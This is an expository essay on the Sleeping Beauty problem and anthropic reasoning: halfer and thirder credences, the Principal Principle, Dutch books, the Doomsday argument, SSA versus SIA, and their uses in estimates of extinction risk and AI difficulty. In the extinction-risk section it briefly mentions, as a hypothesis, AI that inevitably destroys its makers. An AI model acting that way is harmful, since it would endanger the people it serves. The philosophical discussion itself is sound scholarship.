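| Elga's | 3/7 | 1/2 |
| Schwarz's | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| A million days | 0.999998 | 1/2 |
| Lewis's, with dreams | 1/3 | 1/3 |

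Under the repaired rule, Beauty also raises her credence in heads to 2/3 when she learns that it is Monday, as Lewis wanted. In the dreaming version she can't tell four moments apart, so each gets 1/4, and her credence in heads is 1/3 when she wakes. The rule therefore gives halfers a principled reason to treat dreaming Beauty differently from the original one. Ackermans calls this the most plausible defence of Lewis's position but argues that it fails by its own standards.

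Under the rule, Beauty conditionalizes when she learns that it is Monday, so her waking credences determine her credences later that day. If accuracy is what matters, her Sunday plan should take those later credences into account. Judged from Sunday, heads and tails are equally likely, so her most accurate credence in heads after learning that it is Monday is 1/2, not 2/3. Ackermans weights the earlier and later credences equally and uses the Brier score. The best plan is then to wake with credences of about 0.42 in H1, 0.33 in T1 and 0.24 in T2, and to move to about 0.56 in heads on learning that it is Monday. Other weightings are possible, but under the Brier score any weight on the later credences makes the best waking credence in heads less than 1/2.

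Schwarz confines his rule to immediate successors because averaging over a whole future has absurd results of its own. Suppose a coin toss tonight determines whether someone dies soon after waking (heads) or lives for decades (tails). Her first belief tomorrow would make up most of her future beliefs after heads but a tiny part of them after tails, so if she averaged over them all, she should wake up confident of heads. Schwarz concedes that he has no fully general rule.

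In *The Wednesday Sleeping Beauty Problem*, Schwarz considers Kenny Easwaran's question of how confident Beauty should be of heads on Wednesday, after the experiment. The natural answer is 1/2. But if memory loss splits Beauty in two as teleportation splits Fred, then after tails her Monday self has no successor on Wednesday. Waking on Wednesday would then rule out T1, and her credence in heads would rise to (1/2)/(3/4) = 2/3. Schwarz thinks the analogy with Fred fails here, because Beauty was never in danger of not waking up. He can derive 1/2 if she evaluates her plan by what adopting it indicates about her later beliefs. If she evaluates it only by what adopting it causes, he expects the same answer but isn't sure how to derive it.

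## The version in which Beauty is told that it is Monday

Later on Monday, the researchers tell Beauty what day it is, which rules out T2 (tails and Tuesday). On Lewis's figures, her credence in heads then rises to 2/3, because H1 (heads and Monday) was already twice as likely as T1 (tails and Monday). If the researchers wait until Monday night to toss the coin, she is twice as confident of heads as of tails before the toss, although the coin is fair.

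The exact figure depends on setting P(T1) = P(T2). But Karlander and Spectre show in *Sleeping Beauty Meets Monday* that anyone who answers 1/2 on waking and then conditionalizes on its being Monday must end up with a credence in heads above 1/2, unless she was already certain that it was Monday.

The rise in Beauty's credence in heads is larger if tails leads to more wakings. Bostrom (2007), in *Sleeping beauty and self-location*, imagines that after tails she wakes on a million further days. On Lewis's method, her credence in heads then rises from 1/2 to 1,000,001/1,000,002 when she learns that it is Monday. On Elga's method, it rises from 1/1,000,002 to 1/2. Bostrom finds both extremes implausible.

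### The Principal Principle and the prophet

The answer 2/3 seems to break a rule that Lewis himself had proposed in 1980. His Principal Principle is that someone who knows the chance of an outcome should set her credence equal to it. In symbols, if Cr gives a rational person's credences before she has any evidence, and Ch(A) is the chance of A, then

Cr(A given E and Ch(A) = x) = x.

E is the rest of her evidence, which must be *admissible*, meaning that it bears on A only through A's chance. For example, a record of the coin's earlier tosses is admissible. On Monday afternoon Beauty knows that the chance of heads is 1/2, so her credence in heads should be 1/2 unless she has inadmissible evidence.

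Lewis replies that Beauty, on learning that it is Monday, does get evidence "about the future: namely that she is not now in it". He compares her case to that of a prophet with such a good record that we must take seriously the idea that he gets news from the future. The prophet advises people how confident to be about coming events, and Lewis thinks we should follow his advice even when it differs from the known chances. Lewis admits that Beauty's case is a surprising use of this exception to following the known chances, but says he finds it fairly convincing independently of where his argument leads.

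Lewis's argument that the news is relevant is probably not independent of the original question, which is what Beauty's credence in heads should be when she wakes. He calls the news relevant because it raises that credence by 1/6, from 1/2 to 2/3. On Elga's figures it also rises by 1/6, from 1/3 to 1/2. Both sides can therefore agree that the news is relevant. They disagree about whether it moves her credence away from the coin's 1/2 chance of heads or back to it, and that depends on what her credence was when she woke.

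News about the future can change a credence and still be admissible. In *Centering the Principal Principle*, Wilhelm describes Billy, who expects someone to toss two fair coins and is 3/4 confident of at least one head. Billy then hears that one coin is lost, and his credence drops to 1/2. This news is admissible because the chance has also dropped to 1/2. Lewis could answer that Beauty's news is different because the chance of heads stays the same while her credence moves away from it, but that reply assumes her credence was 1/2 before she heard the news.

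Bostrom adds that Lewis treats similar pieces of evidence differently. Suppose the researchers toss the coin just before Beauty wakes on Monday. On waking, she learns that she is now in the period after the toss. If learning that she is not in the future can be evidence about the coin toss, Lewis needs to explain why learning that she is in the period after the toss cannot be, and he gives no reason.

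Lewis's theory of chance leaves room for his exception, because it treats chances as summaries of patterns of uncentred facts, which needn't reflect everything a person can learn about where she is in time. But "I am awake now" could just as well be inadmissible for the same reason. Thirders need that exception, because their credence in heads departs from the chance when Beauty wakes, even though, as Wilhelm points out, she knows then that the chance of heads on Monday morning is 1/2. Bostrom concludes that what counts as admissible has to follow from a solution to the problem and can't be assumed in advance.

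Burock (2022), in *Sleeping Beauty Remains Undecided*, offers another defense of halfers, arguing that the credence of 1/2 on Monday rests on two pieces of information, that it is Monday and that nobody has tossed the coin yet, and that Elga's derivation leaves out the second. But if the toss is on Monday night, Beauty knows that the second follows from the first, so adding it changes nothing. Burock's objection works only if her credence can depend on when the researchers toss the coin, and Lewis agreed with Elga that it cannot.

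### Double halfing

Double halfers avoid 2/3 by keeping Beauty's credence at 1/2 throughout. Bostrom's main reason for doing so is a case he calls Beauty the High Roller. On Monday only, the researchers offer Beauty a bet on ten tosses of a fair coin. If all ten land heads, she wins $1,000 and the experiment ends. Otherwise she loses $100,000 and wakes every day for a million days in all, with her memory erased each time.

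The chance of ten heads is 1/1,024. But Lewis's method spreads the probability of losing over a million wakings, so learning that this is the first makes her more than 99 per cent confident of winning. She should then take the bet, which Bostrom thinks would be crazy. Schwarz, who defends Lewis's answer to the original problem, agrees that the answer would be problematic here and says that his own accuracy standard does not support it.

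Bostrom claims that double halfing is compatible with conditionalization. When the researchers tell Beauty the day, she moves from a stage of her life at which she doesn't know it to one at which she does. Strictly, she learns that she is now at the second stage, and until then she gave that a credence of 0. A probability conditional on something with probability 0 is undefined, so conditionalization doesn't determine what she should believe next.

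But this applies to all learning. Someone who learns that a die landed on an even number was also certain, a moment before, that she had not yet learned it. Bostrom answers that such changes usually make no difference and can be ignored. He makes an exception for Beauty because ignoring the change in her case leads to results like the High Roller bet.

Meacham (2008), in *Sleeping Beauty and the Dynamics of De Se Beliefs*, proposes replacing standard conditionalization with *compartmentalized conditionalization*. Under this rule, a person first divides her credence among the worlds her evidence leaves open, then divides each world's share among the times and places she might occupy in it. When Beauty wakes, heads and tails are both still possible, so each gets 1/2, and she splits the tails half between Monday (T1) and Tuesday (T2). Learning that it is Monday rules out T2 but doesn't rule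 out any world, so all of the tails half goes to T1 and heads stays at 1/2.

Meacham argues that this rule deals better with the passage of time. When a clock changes from 9:00 to 9:01, someone watching it replaces every possibility in which it is 9:00 with one in which it is 9:01. If her credences about the world are sums of her credences in such possibilities, we need a further principle to keep them from changing erratically each minute. Under Meacham's rule they stay the same, because she hasn't ruled out any world.

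The drawback is that learning the time can never change a credence about the world unless it rules out a world. That seems too strong for "it is Monday", which was already true while Beauty was wondering about it. Ackermans (2025), in *A double-halfer embarrassment*, points out that several amended versions of conditionalization change the rule for facts that change over time but keep it for discovering something that was already true. Dorr's skylight case is also a problem for Meacham, whose rule compares worlds by uncentred evidence and so it too lowers Beauty's credence in heads below 1/2 when she wakes and sees rain.

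### An idle second toss

In 2012 the philosopher Michael Titelbaum added a second coin toss to the experiment to challenge double halfers. The researchers toss a fair coin on Monday after Beauty wakes, and the result determines whether they wake her on Tuesday. They also toss a coin on Tuesday, whether or not she is awake, but that result affects nothing. When she wakes without knowing the day, how confident should she be that *today's* toss will land heads?

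In H1 today's toss is Monday's and lands heads. In T1 it is Monday's and lands tails. In T2 it is Tuesday's, which has an even chance of heads. The totals are:

- Halfers: 1/2 + (1/4 × 1/2) = 5/8.
- Thirders: 1/3 + (1/3 × 1/2) = 1/2.

Titelbaum imagines the researchers putting the coin in Beauty's hand and offering to let her toss it. A halfer has to say that she should still be more than 50 per cent confident of heads. Lewis had already accepted a result like this, but double halfers reject his answer of 2/3 because they think nothing Beauty learns should move her from 1/2 for a fair coin.

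Double halfers also face a difficulty that Lewis avoids. A double halfer knows that her credence in heads for today's toss will be 1/2 whether she learns that it is Monday or Tuesday, yet before she learns the day, her credence is 5/8. On Lewis's view, her credence will be 2/3 if she learns that it is Monday and 1/2 if she learns that it is Tuesday, and the weighted average, 3/4 × 2/3 + 1/4 × 1/2, is 5/8.

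Pust, in *No Double-Halfer Embarrassment*, accepts the figure of 5/8 but argues that thirders have no better claim to 1/2. He appeals to the theory of *direct inference*, which covers reasoning from known chances to credences. Beauty knows that today's toss is a fair toss on a day when she is awake, which supports 1/2. She also knows the chances for the experiment as a whole:

- With chance 1/2, there is only one toss on a day when she is awake, and it lands heads.
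- With chance 1/4, there are two such tosses, one heads and one tails.
- With chance 1/4, there are two such tosses, and both land tails.

Today's toss is certain to land heads in the first case, has a probability of 1/2 in the second, and can't land heads in the third. This reasoning supports 5/8. When two known chances conflict, the usual advice is to use the one with the more specific description. Pust argues that neither is more specific here, because one describes a toss within an experiment and the other describes the experiment. Direct inference therefore supports neither answer. He adds that direct inference rules out Lewis's 2/3 in the original problem, because the single Monday toss has no such conflicting chance. Double halfers can therefore still reject Lewis's view.

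Ackermans replies that Pust's derivation of 5/8 starts from the halfer answer. The first of the three cases happens exactly when Monday's coin lands heads, so giving it a credence of 1/2 assumes that being awake is no evidence about that coin. Ackermans argues that it is evidence, because on waking Beauty learns that either the coin landed tails or it is Monday. If she had been unsure of this, as she is in the dreaming case, learning it would make tails more likely. Ackermans concludes that her waking evidence is inadmissible for Monday's toss, but sees no comparable reason to call it inadmissible for today's toss.

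Pust argued in 2012 that nobody can conditionalize on evidence that is essentially about the present time. Ackermans answers that we need only compare what a rational person would believe with and without the evidence, even if nobody moves from one state to the other. A halfer who thinks the dreaming case has no bearing on the original can still reject this argument. But double halfers need a separate argument that being awake is admissible evidence for Monday's toss and inadmissible for today's, and Ackermans finds none in Pust's reply.

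### Betting on the coin

A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that a person accepts one by one but that together guarantee a loss. Philosophers often take being open to a Dutch book as a sign that a person's credences are irrational. In 2004 Christopher Hitchcock used one against halfers. On Sunday, Beauty takes a bet that wins $15 on tails and loses $15 on heads. At each waking she takes an even bet of $10 on heads. At credence 1/2 all of these bets are fair, and a few extra cents on each prize would make them attractive. Yet she loses $5 overall whether the coin lands heads (−15 + 10) or tails (15 − 10 − 10).

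This assumes that a halfer will accept an even bet at every waking. By Hawley's reasoning about the earlier bets, she would decline. She would be following *evidential decision theory*, treating her present choice as a sign of what she does at the other waking and so counting the tails loss twice. Under *causal decision theory*, she considers only what her present choice causes. Accepting now then adds only one bet, which looks fair.

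In *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* (2008), Schwarz argues that even a halfer who follows causal decision theory and loses money needn't be irrational. He compares her to someone playing a game with a clone, in which each player does better by making a certain choice, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both make it than if neither does. Beauty can't control at one waking what she does at the other. If she is going to bet at the other waking, refusing now would only make her expected result worse.

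Thirders who follow causal decision theory avoid a sure loss from Hitchcock's bets, but those who follow evidential decision theory can still be led into one by other bets. Suppose that at each waking a thirder can take a bet that wins $4 on tails and loses $14 on heads. If she reasons evidentially, she treats taking the bet now as evidence that she takes it at every waking, so she counts $8 for tails and expects 2/3 × $8 − 1/3 × $14, a gain of about 67 cents. If she also took an even bet of $11 on heads on Sunday, she loses $3 however the coin lands. Repeated bets like these test a credence and a decision theory together.

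Bostrom considers a Beauty who goes through the whole experiment many times and can't tell which run she is in. Betting on heads at even odds would lose her money over time, but his view also tells her to be only about 1/3 confident that the coin landed heads in her current run, or 5/12 confident if there are just two runs. The betting losses therefore don't count against his answer of 1/2 for a single run, though it is odd that her credence should depend on how many other runs there are.

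Draper and Pust (2008), in *Diachronic Dutch books and sleeping beauty*, doubt that Hitchcock's argument works and offer a new one for 1/3. The 2/3 result allows a simple book of two bets, one on Sunday and one after Beauty learns that it is Monday. The table gives an example of this book, a book against double halfers, and one that Schwarz proposed against thirders in 2025. Each pair of figures is Beauty's gain or loss in dollars after heads and after tails.

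| Beauty's view | First bet | Second bet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewisian halfer | Sunday: −15 / +15 | Once she knows it is Monday: +12 / −18 | −3 / −3 |
| Double halfer | Each waking, void on Tuesday: +10 / −18 | Once she knows it is Monday: −14 / +14 | −4 / −4 |
| Thirder | Sunday: +8 / −7 | Monday, before she knows the day: −9 / +6 | −1 / −1 |

The Lewisian halfer accepts the second bet because she is 2/3 confident of heads once she is told that it is Monday. She makes each choice only once, so her loss doesn't come from repeating a bet. Schwarz concedes that such Dutch books work against halfers. He replies that the threat of memory loss forces Beauty to depart from ideal rationality, so it is not surprising that someone can exploit her.

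The Dutch book against double halfers uses the standard betting argument for conditionalization. On waking, a double halfer's credences imply that heads is 2/3 likely if it is Monday, so she accepts the first bet. When she learns that it is Monday, her credence in heads is 1/2, so she accepts the second. The first bet is void on Tuesday, so again the argument doesn't rely on a repeated choice.

Schwarz's Dutch book against thirders has a weakness, as he points out. If Beauty knows that the second bet is offered only on Monday, she learns the day when she gets the offer. Her credence in heads then returns to 1/2, and she declines the bet. He therefore changes the terms so that she can say "deal" at every waking. If the coin lands heads, saying it costs her $9. If it lands tails, she receives a single payment of $6, but only by saying it on both days.

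Let q be her credence, conditional on tails, that she says "deal" at the other waking. A thirder who follows causal decision theory values the deal at −$9 × 1/3 + $6 × 2/3 × q, which is at least zero when q is 3/4 or more. If she is confident enough that she accepts at the other waking, she also accepts now, and combined with the Sunday bet this guarantees a loss of $1. If she is confident that she declines at the other waking, she can consistently decline now.

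Milano argues in *Bayesian Beauty* that thirders are not open to Dutch books of this kind. Schwarz's deal is a counterexample only if a bet may depend on what Beauty does at two wakings, and halfers object to Hitchcock's bets for much the same reason. The Dutch book against Lewis's 2/3 does not require a bet that depends on two wakings.

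## The Doomsday argument, extinction risk and AI

Lewis's figures for Monday, both in the original experiment and in Bostrom's version with a million further wakings, follow a single formula. Suppose that Beauty wakes once after heads and N times after tails. A Lewisian halfer gives a credence of 1/2 to the heads waking and 1/(2N) to each tails waking. When she learns that it is the first day, only the heads waking and the first tails waking remain, and her credence in heads becomes

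(1/2) / (1/2 + 1/(2N)) = N/(N + 1).

If tails brings N wakings, a halfer who follows Lewis raises her credence in heads from 1/2 to N/(N + 1) when she learns that this is her first waking. That is 2/3 for two wakings, 10/11 for ten and 1,000/1,001 for a thousand. A thirder spreads her credence evenly over all N + 1 possible wakings, so her credence in heads starts at 1/(N + 1) and is always 1/2 after she learns the same thing.

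The Doomsday argument, developed by the physicist Brandon Carter and the philosopher John Leslie, has the same form as Lewis's argument. It uses a person's *birth rank*, her position in the order of all human births, in place of the day. If humanity dies out soon, every human has a fairly low rank. If it survives for millions of years, most humans have far higher ranks than anyone alive today. The argument concludes that a person who learns that her rank is low should become more confident that humanity will die out soon, just as Lewis's Beauty becomes more confident of heads on learning that it is the first day.

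### A worked example

*The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* (Olum, 2000) simplifies the question to whether 200 billion or 200 trillion humans will ever live. Olum counts about 60 billion births so far, so people alive today exist on either hypothesis.

The argument relies on the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), which is that a person should reason as if she were a random member of the actual observers in her *reference class*, the group she compares herself with. If that class is all humans, her particular rank has a probability of 1 in 200 billion on the smaller total and 1 in 200 trillion on the larger. It is therefore 1,000 times more probable on the smaller total. Suppose that her ordinary evidence about wars, asteroids and other dangers leads her to give the smaller total 1 per cent. Conditionalizing on her rank raises this to

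0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 1/1,000) ≈ 0.91.

If she had started at 50 per cent, she would have reached 1,000/1,001, which is the Lewisian halfer's formula with N = 1,000.

A common reply adds the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), under which a person's existence favours hypotheses with more observers, in proportion to the number of observers. This multiplies the odds of the larger total by 1,000 before she considers her rank, and learning her rank then divides them by 1,000.

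| What she has taken into account | Credence in smaller total, SSA only | Credence in smaller total, SSA and SIA |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary evidence about extinction | 1% | 1% |
| Also that she exists | 1% | 0.001% |
| Also her birth rank | 91% | 1% |

Beauty's credence in heads changes in the same two ways. A Lewisian halfer starts at 1/2 on Sunday, stays at 1/2 on waking, and moves to 2/3 on learning that it is Monday. A thirder also starts at 1/2, but drops to 1/3 on waking and returns to 1/2 on learning that it is Monday.

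### Where the analogy breaks

Lewis starts from a credence that Beauty held on Sunday and asks what could have changed it. Nobody held a credence about humanity's future before being born, so the Doomsday argument has no earlier credence to preserve. It needs two further premises, SSA and the assumption that our ordinary estimates of extinction risk don't already account for our birth rank.

Dieks (2007) denies that assumption in *Reasoning about the future*. When we use the probabilities that science gives us, we already know that we live now, some time before the events in question. If we forgot the date, our credences should change drastically, and learning it again would return them to their earlier values. Dieks reaches this conclusion without SIA. He adds that thirders should find the Doomsday argument ineffective, while halfers should agree that doom is imminent, though he thinks they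 are wrong.

But a halfer who relies only on Lewis's argument can resist that last commitment. Olum describes two experiments that show how. In both, a fair coin determines whether an experimenter fills ten numbered rooms (heads) or a thousand (tails), and you find yourself in one of the first ten.

- In the random version, the experimenter picks everyone at random from a large pool. Being picked at all is 100 times more likely after tails, so your credence in heads starts at 1/101 and rises to 1/2 when you see your room number.
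- In the guaranteed version, the experimenter includes you however the coin lands. Your credence in heads starts at 1/2 and rises to 100/101.

Beauty knew on Sunday that she was guaranteed to wake at least once. Olum argues that coming into existence is like the random version, because nobody was guaranteed to exist. At most ten people in his example could be guaranteed a place on both outcomes, yet everyone ever born could use the Doomsday argument. A Lewisian halfer can accept all this and still answer 2/3 on Monday.

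SSA doesn't automatically give Lewis's answer either. Beauty is a single observer, so applying SSA to her requires Bostrom's stronger version, which replaces observers with *observer-moments*, short stretches of conscious life. If the reference class contains only her wakings in the experiment, her credence in heads is 1/2. If it also contains 1,000 other moments that occur however the coin lands, the probability of being in one of her wakings is 1/1,001 after heads and 2/1,002 after tails. Her credence in heads is then about 0.334, close to the thirder's answer.

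Thirders also need not accept SIA. The extra people in a long human future will never exist if humanity dies out early. They are like the second copy of Fred in Schwarz's teleporter case, who may also never exist, whereas Beauty still exists on Tuesday after heads but is asleep. A thirder who answers 1/2 for Fred therefore needs another reason to accept SIA.

Olum defends the self-indication assumption (SIA) with an example in which a coin toss creates ten billion people if it lands tails and a smaller number, n, if it lands heads. Without SIA, a person who knows only that she exists should give heads a credence of 1/2 whether n is a million or one. When n is zero, her credence must suddenly drop to 0, since she couldn't exist after heads. With SIA, it falls smoothly towards 0 as n shrinks.

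### Adam's deer and the royal flushes

Adelstein (2024), in *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed*, argues that anyone who rejects SIA must make absurd predictions about chance events. One of his examples comes from Bostrom. Adam and Eve are the first two humans, and they know that if they have a child they will have billions of descendants. Adam is tired of hunting, so they firmly resolve to have a child unless a wounded deer limps past their cave. If no deer comes, they will be the first two people out of billions, which is extremely improbable under SSA, so SSA implies that Adam can expect a deer to come.

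In Adelstein's example, a machine will ensure that more than Graham's number of people live in the future unless the next 100 hands in a certain poker game are all royal flushes. Graham's number is far too large to write out in ordinary notation. Adelstein argues that without SIA, we should expect the royal flushes.

He then uses the same reasoning against halfers. In his example, Beauty will wake on infinitely many days unless a poker game at the end of the first day produces ten royal flushes in a row. A halfer who learns that it is the first day should be certain that the royal flushes are coming, because if she wakes on infinitely many equally likely days, the probability that this is the first is zero.

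The infinite version has a technical flaw. If each of infinitely many days has probability zero, the standard rules for adding probabilities don't let the total come to 1. But a finite number of wakings makes the same point. The chance of ten royal flushes in a row, in five-card hands, is about 1 in 10^58. Suppose Beauty wakes 10^60 times if the flushes don't come up. Once she learns that it is the first day, Lewis's method makes her about 99 per cent confident that they did. Like Bostrom's High Roller case, this is a serious problem for Lewis because it follows from his own calculation without any assumption about birth.

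Double halfers avoid the Doomsday argument by keeping their credence unchanged when they learn the day. Adelstein objects to a similar view about birth rank. If learning that you are early never counts against a large population, while learning that you are late proves that the population is large, then before you learn your rank you should expect your confidence in a large population to rise. But if you expect that, you should already be more confident.

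Bostrom accepts that Adam may rationally expect the deer but denies that Adam has any power over it. He says that sound probabilistic reasoning will sometimes mislead people in unusual circumstances. Adelstein replies that Adam has no good reason to expect a deer in the first place, whether or not one appears.

The astronomer Milan Ćirković suggests that Adam should instead doubt that he will carry out his plan. To block this reply, Adelstein imagines a device that will destroy the world only if a random number from 1 to 50 is 47, in a world that faces few other dangers. If survival would multiply the total number of people by 1,000, SSA raises the credence that the number is 47 from 2 per cent to about 95 per cent. This prediction is still hard to believe, even though the example involves no plan to doubt.

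A defender of SSA can also leave future people out of the reference class. Early humans are then no longer an unusual part of the class, and the shift disappears. Adelstein finds this arbitrary, and imagines an Adam who doesn't yet know that he is the first human. If Adam gives equal credence to a population of one and a population of ten billion, he should strongly favour the smaller one after learning that he is first, whichever reference class he uses. This argument is persuasive if equal credence is the right starting point, but a defender of SIA also denies that it is.

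Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, also reject small reference classes. (This Lewis is the astrophysicist Geraint Lewis.) They argue that the class must be at least as large as the population in question, and that enlarging it further doesn't change the conclusion. Someone estimating how many humans will ever live can treat herself as a random member of our species or of the whole genus *Homo*. The second choice multiplies the likelihood by the fraction of the genus that belongs to our species, a separate unknown that she can also estimate.

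Brewer and colleagues calculate the probability that a person with exactly Alice's memories exists and is the one selected from the population. Alice's memories include her birth rank, so only one position in history could be hers, and a larger population doesn't give her more chances to exist. Selecting her from a total population of N then contributes a factor of 1/N. This is the Doomsday argument's penalty with no SIA factor to cancel it, and for Olum's two totals it again gives 91 per cent. They accept that the last surviving human should similarly doubt that many people had lived before her, though she would normally have strong evidence about the past. Their derivation shows how SSA leads to the penalty, but someone who rejects the selection step has no reason to accept the result.

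### The presumptuous philosopher

The best-known objection to SIA is another of Bostrom's examples. Physicists have narrowed the possible theories of everything to two, which their evidence supports equally. Under the first, the universe contains a trillion trillion observers, and under the second it contains a trillion times as many. The physicists are about to run a simple experiment to decide between the theories when a philosopher tells them not to bother, because SIA already makes the second a trillion times more likely.

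Olum accepts the philosopher's reasoning if the two theories are equally likely before anyone counts observers. But he suggests that theories describing larger universes may deserve lower starting credences, which could cancel the advantage they gain from having more observers.

Adelstein accepts it too. He compares it to inferring that Caesar crossed the Rubicon, since both use present evidence to learn how the world already is. SIA doesn't let anyone predict tomorrow's poker hands, because an early birth rank cancels the advantage of a large future population. He also points out that nobody should be certain of SIA, so the physicists should still run their experiment. This makes the philosopher's advice less extreme in practice, but someone who was certain of SIA would still have to ignore almost any experimental result.

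SSA has a similar problem in the opposite direction. Adelstein imagines archaeologists who find strong evidence that quadrillions of prehistoric humans once lived. Under SSA, a philosopher could dismiss their data because we would then be surprisingly late among humans. Lacki (2021), in *The Noonday Argument*, calls the Doomsday argument a presumptuous philosopher problem "in spirit too". If astronomers discovered a society spread across the galaxy, with perhaps 10^20 members at any one time, SSA would count so heavily against it that a hoax would be the better explanation, even if the chance of one were only one in a billion. Lacki argues that SSA, taken far enough, leads to solipsism, because the hypothesis with the fewest observers always does best.

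### Thomas's version of the Principal Principle

Thomas (2021), in *Doomsday and objective chance*, avoids the Doomsday conclusion without treating existence as evidence. He revises Lewis's rule about known chances so that it applies when a person knows exactly where she is in each world her evidence leaves open. Let E and H be claims about the world that don't depend on who or when one is, and let "I am G" pick out exactly one person and time in every world where E is true. Then

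Cr(H given E, I am G, and the chance of H given E is p) = p.

Once Beauty learns that it is Monday, her evidence fits one moment in the heads world and one in the tails world. The principle therefore gives heads a credence of 1/2, and by conditionalization H1 (heads and Monday) and T1 (tails and Monday) must have been equally likely when she woke. Thomas then supposes that she had instead learned that she was in either H1 or T2 (tails and Tuesday). This evidence also fits one moment in each world, so by the same reasoning H1 and T2 must have been equally likely. All three possibilities therefore have a credence of 1/3. Elga had to assume that T1 and T2 were equally likely, but Thomas derives this from the known chances.

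In Thomas's Doomsday example, humanity has a 1/2 chance of dying out after 100 billion people and a 1/2 chance of reaching 100 quadrillion. Someone who knows she is the 70 billionth person knows her place in both worlds, so her credence in early extinction should be 1/2. Before she learned her rank, she should have been about a million times more confident in the long future than in early extinction. Thomas isn't troubled by this because a person who knows nothing about her place in history is in such a strange position that we have no firm intuitions about her.

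A Lewisian halfer will reject the principle at the first step, since it rules out a credence of 2/3 in heads on Monday. Thomas can reply that his principle treats Sunday and Monday alike, because Beauty knows which day it is on both. He doubts that Lewis's claim about inadmissible evidence has any independent justification. His principle covers only outcomes with known chances, so by itself it doesn't support the presumptuous philosopher's preference between two physical theories.

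Thomas's view has a drawback. If the universe is very large, it may contain exact duplicates of us, and then our evidence doesn't identify a single person in each world. Suppose that the 100 quadrillion people in the long future consist of a million widely separated copies of the 100 billion in the short one. Thomas concedes that his view would then make a person extremely confident that the future will be long, even if she knew everything she could learn from telescopes.

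### Uses in estimates of extinction risk

Mogensen (2019), in *Doomsday rings twice*, bases a version of the argument on our importance instead of our birth rank. Many writers think humanity is passing through a uniquely dangerous period, after which it will be either extinct or safe for a very long time. If so, people alive now have an unusual influence over the whole future. Mogensen supposes that 10 billion people have this influence, out of a total of 100 billion humans if we die out soon or 100 trillion if we survive. A random human is 1,000 times more likely to be one of the 10 billion if we die out soon, so SSA raises a 5 per cent credence in early extinction to about 98 per cent.

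Mogensen thinks that SIA can't cancel this shift. In his view, the fact that I am here now, at a place and time that exactly one person occupies on either hypothesis, already offsets SIA's preference for large populations. That fact implies that I am among the first 100 billion humans, so learning my exact birth rank adds nothing. But it doesn't imply that I am important, and he therefore counts my importance as further evidence for extinction.

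His own figures count against this last step. Among the first 100 billion humans, 10 billion are important whether or not humanity survives. If I know I am in that group, my probability of being important is 10 per cent on either hypothesis, so learning that I am important shouldn't change my credence in extinction. SIA seems to cancel this argument as well as the original. Mogensen himself leans towards a different response, that we have much less influence over the long-run future than we thought. That would matter to anyone deciding whether to work on reducing extinction risk.

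SIA can also imply a high risk of extinction, depending on what we assume about the rest of the universe. Some barrier must explain why we see no alien civilizations, and it could come before or after the stage that humanity has reached. In 2010 Katja Grace argued that SIA favours a later barrier, because more civilizations then reach our stage and more observers like us exist. As a possible late barrier, Adelstein mentions AI that is required for travel between galaxies but inevitably destroys its makers. He grants that SIA favours the later barrier if all else is equal, but points out that SIA also favours an infinite population, in which case an early barrier and a late one leave the same number of people.

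### Uses in work on AI

Shulman and Bostrom (2012) explain in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* that SSA and SIA also give different answers about whether human evolution shows that AI is easy to build. If blind evolution produced human intelligence, engineers might be expected to produce it too. But every evolved civilization will find that evolution produced intelligence on its own planet, even if this happens on only one life-bearing planet in 10^1000.

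Under SSA, with evolved intelligent beings as the reference class, we can't infer from our existence whether intelligence evolves easily. Shulman and Bostrom instead look for abilities that evolved more than once. Our last common ancestor with the octopus was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses independently evolved memory and tool use. This rules out some ways intelligence could be hard to evolve, but it doesn't rule out a lucky step before the two lines separated, such as the first nervous system, or one after animals had become as intelligent as octopuses and crows.

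If someone starts out equally confident that intelligence evolves on most planets with life and that it evolves on only one in 10^1000, then under SIA our existence makes the first hypothesis about 10^1000 times more likely than the second. Shulman and Bostrom add that if intelligence evolved very easily, it would usually appear earlier in a planet's history than ours did, so SIA might favour an intermediate difficulty.

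The answer also affected estimates of the computing power that AI would need. Shulman and Bostrom calculated that simulating a billion years of nervous systems on Earth within one year would take between 10^31 and 10^44 basic arithmetic operations per second. A more efficient search could lower that figure, but if Earth was extraordinarily lucky, engineers copying evolution might have to simulate a vast number of planets. This question matters less now because the abilities of existing AI systems are far more direct evidence about the difficulty of AI than human evolution is.

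More recent work applying SSA or SIA to AI seems scarce. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) uses SSA to criticise methods that align AI with observed human behaviour. Its argument is that a sample of humans is biased if the reference class covers every environment in which AI might operate. This point about sampling gives no estimate of the risk from AI.

Little of this applied work discusses Lewis's argument itself. Shulman and Bostrom cite his paper in two footnotes, and in one they list him among those who use SSA "implicitly or explicitly". His figures for Beauty fit SSA well enough, but nothing in his paper requires treating one's own birth as a random draw.
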